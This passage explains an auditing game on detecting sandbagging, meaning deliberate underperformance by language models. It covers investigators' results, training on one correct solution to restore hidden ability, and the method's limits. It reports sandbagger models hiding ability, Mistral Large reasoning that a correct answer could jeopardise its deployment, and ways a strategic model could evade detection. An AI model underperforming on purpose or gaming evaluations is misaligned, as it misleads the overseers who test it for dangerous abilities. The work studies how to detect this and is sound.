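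An easier practice round had gone better. The investigators identified one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and did not accuse any honest models. The sandbagger they caught had made obviously deliberate errors, such as subtracting 1 from a number for no reason.

In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom argue that its sandbaggers may have been unrealistically hard to detect, because training had given them a fixed habit and they never had to reason about when to underperform. A model that had to decide this itself might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, as Mistral Large did when it wrote that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment. The game included only ten models across both rounds and one team of investigators, which is too small a sample to measure how often any method works.

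### Training on a single correct solution

The most effective method in the game was training on one correct solution. The investigators picked a problem the model struggled with, trained the model repeatedly on a stronger model's solution, and ran the whole test again. One example can't teach a model much new science or programming, so a large improvement suggests the model already had the ability.

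This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers on every test where they had been underperforming. Cedar's gains were large enough to change the investigators' minds about it. Training Oak on the hacking exercises would have raised its score on them by 35 percentage points, but the investigators ran out of time to do this and only learned of the gain after the game. They had trained Oak on reasoning and programming, which didn't improve its hacking at all. Training on one test can therefore fail to reveal a model that underperforms only on another.

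Some honest models improved too. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, so the investigators still suspected it. The small reference model gained ten points on some of the reasoning tasks, whether it trained on a reasoning solution or a programming one. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the moves in the example.

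The size of a gain from training doesn't show how much ability a model was hiding. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 when the researchers gave it the password. The difference may include both new learning and existing ability that ordinary prompts had failed to bring out. The researchers also kept each model's highest-scoring version from training, which slightly inflates every model's gain.

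Separating items can make the comparison fairer, because weaker models' honest failures on them provide a baseline. The evaluator can choose several honest models whose starting scores are similar to the suspect's, train them and the suspect on the same solution, and compare their gains on other separating items. If the honest models start near 30% and gain between 2 and 12 points while the suspect gains 35, ordinary learning is unlikely to explain the difference. One honest model isn't enough, because honest models in the game responded so differently to prompts that comparing them with the single reference model was misleading.

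Even a gain of 35 points would show only that the suspect had performed below its ability, not that it had done so on purpose. The reason may not matter for a decision about safeguards. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on correct solutions before testing them for dangerous abilities, which removes both deliberate and accidental underperformance. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that detecting sandbagging is still important, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

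The training isn't always possible. Outside evaluators often lack the access to train a model, and nobody may be able to write correct solutions to open-ended research tasks for it to train on. Evaluators could use reinforcement learning instead, but if the model deliberately fails every attempt, there is nothing to reward. A more strategic model could also perform well on tasks that look like training and continue to underperform elsewhere. Password-locked models don't plan in this way, so it may be harder to train a model that is really sandbagging to stop underperforming.
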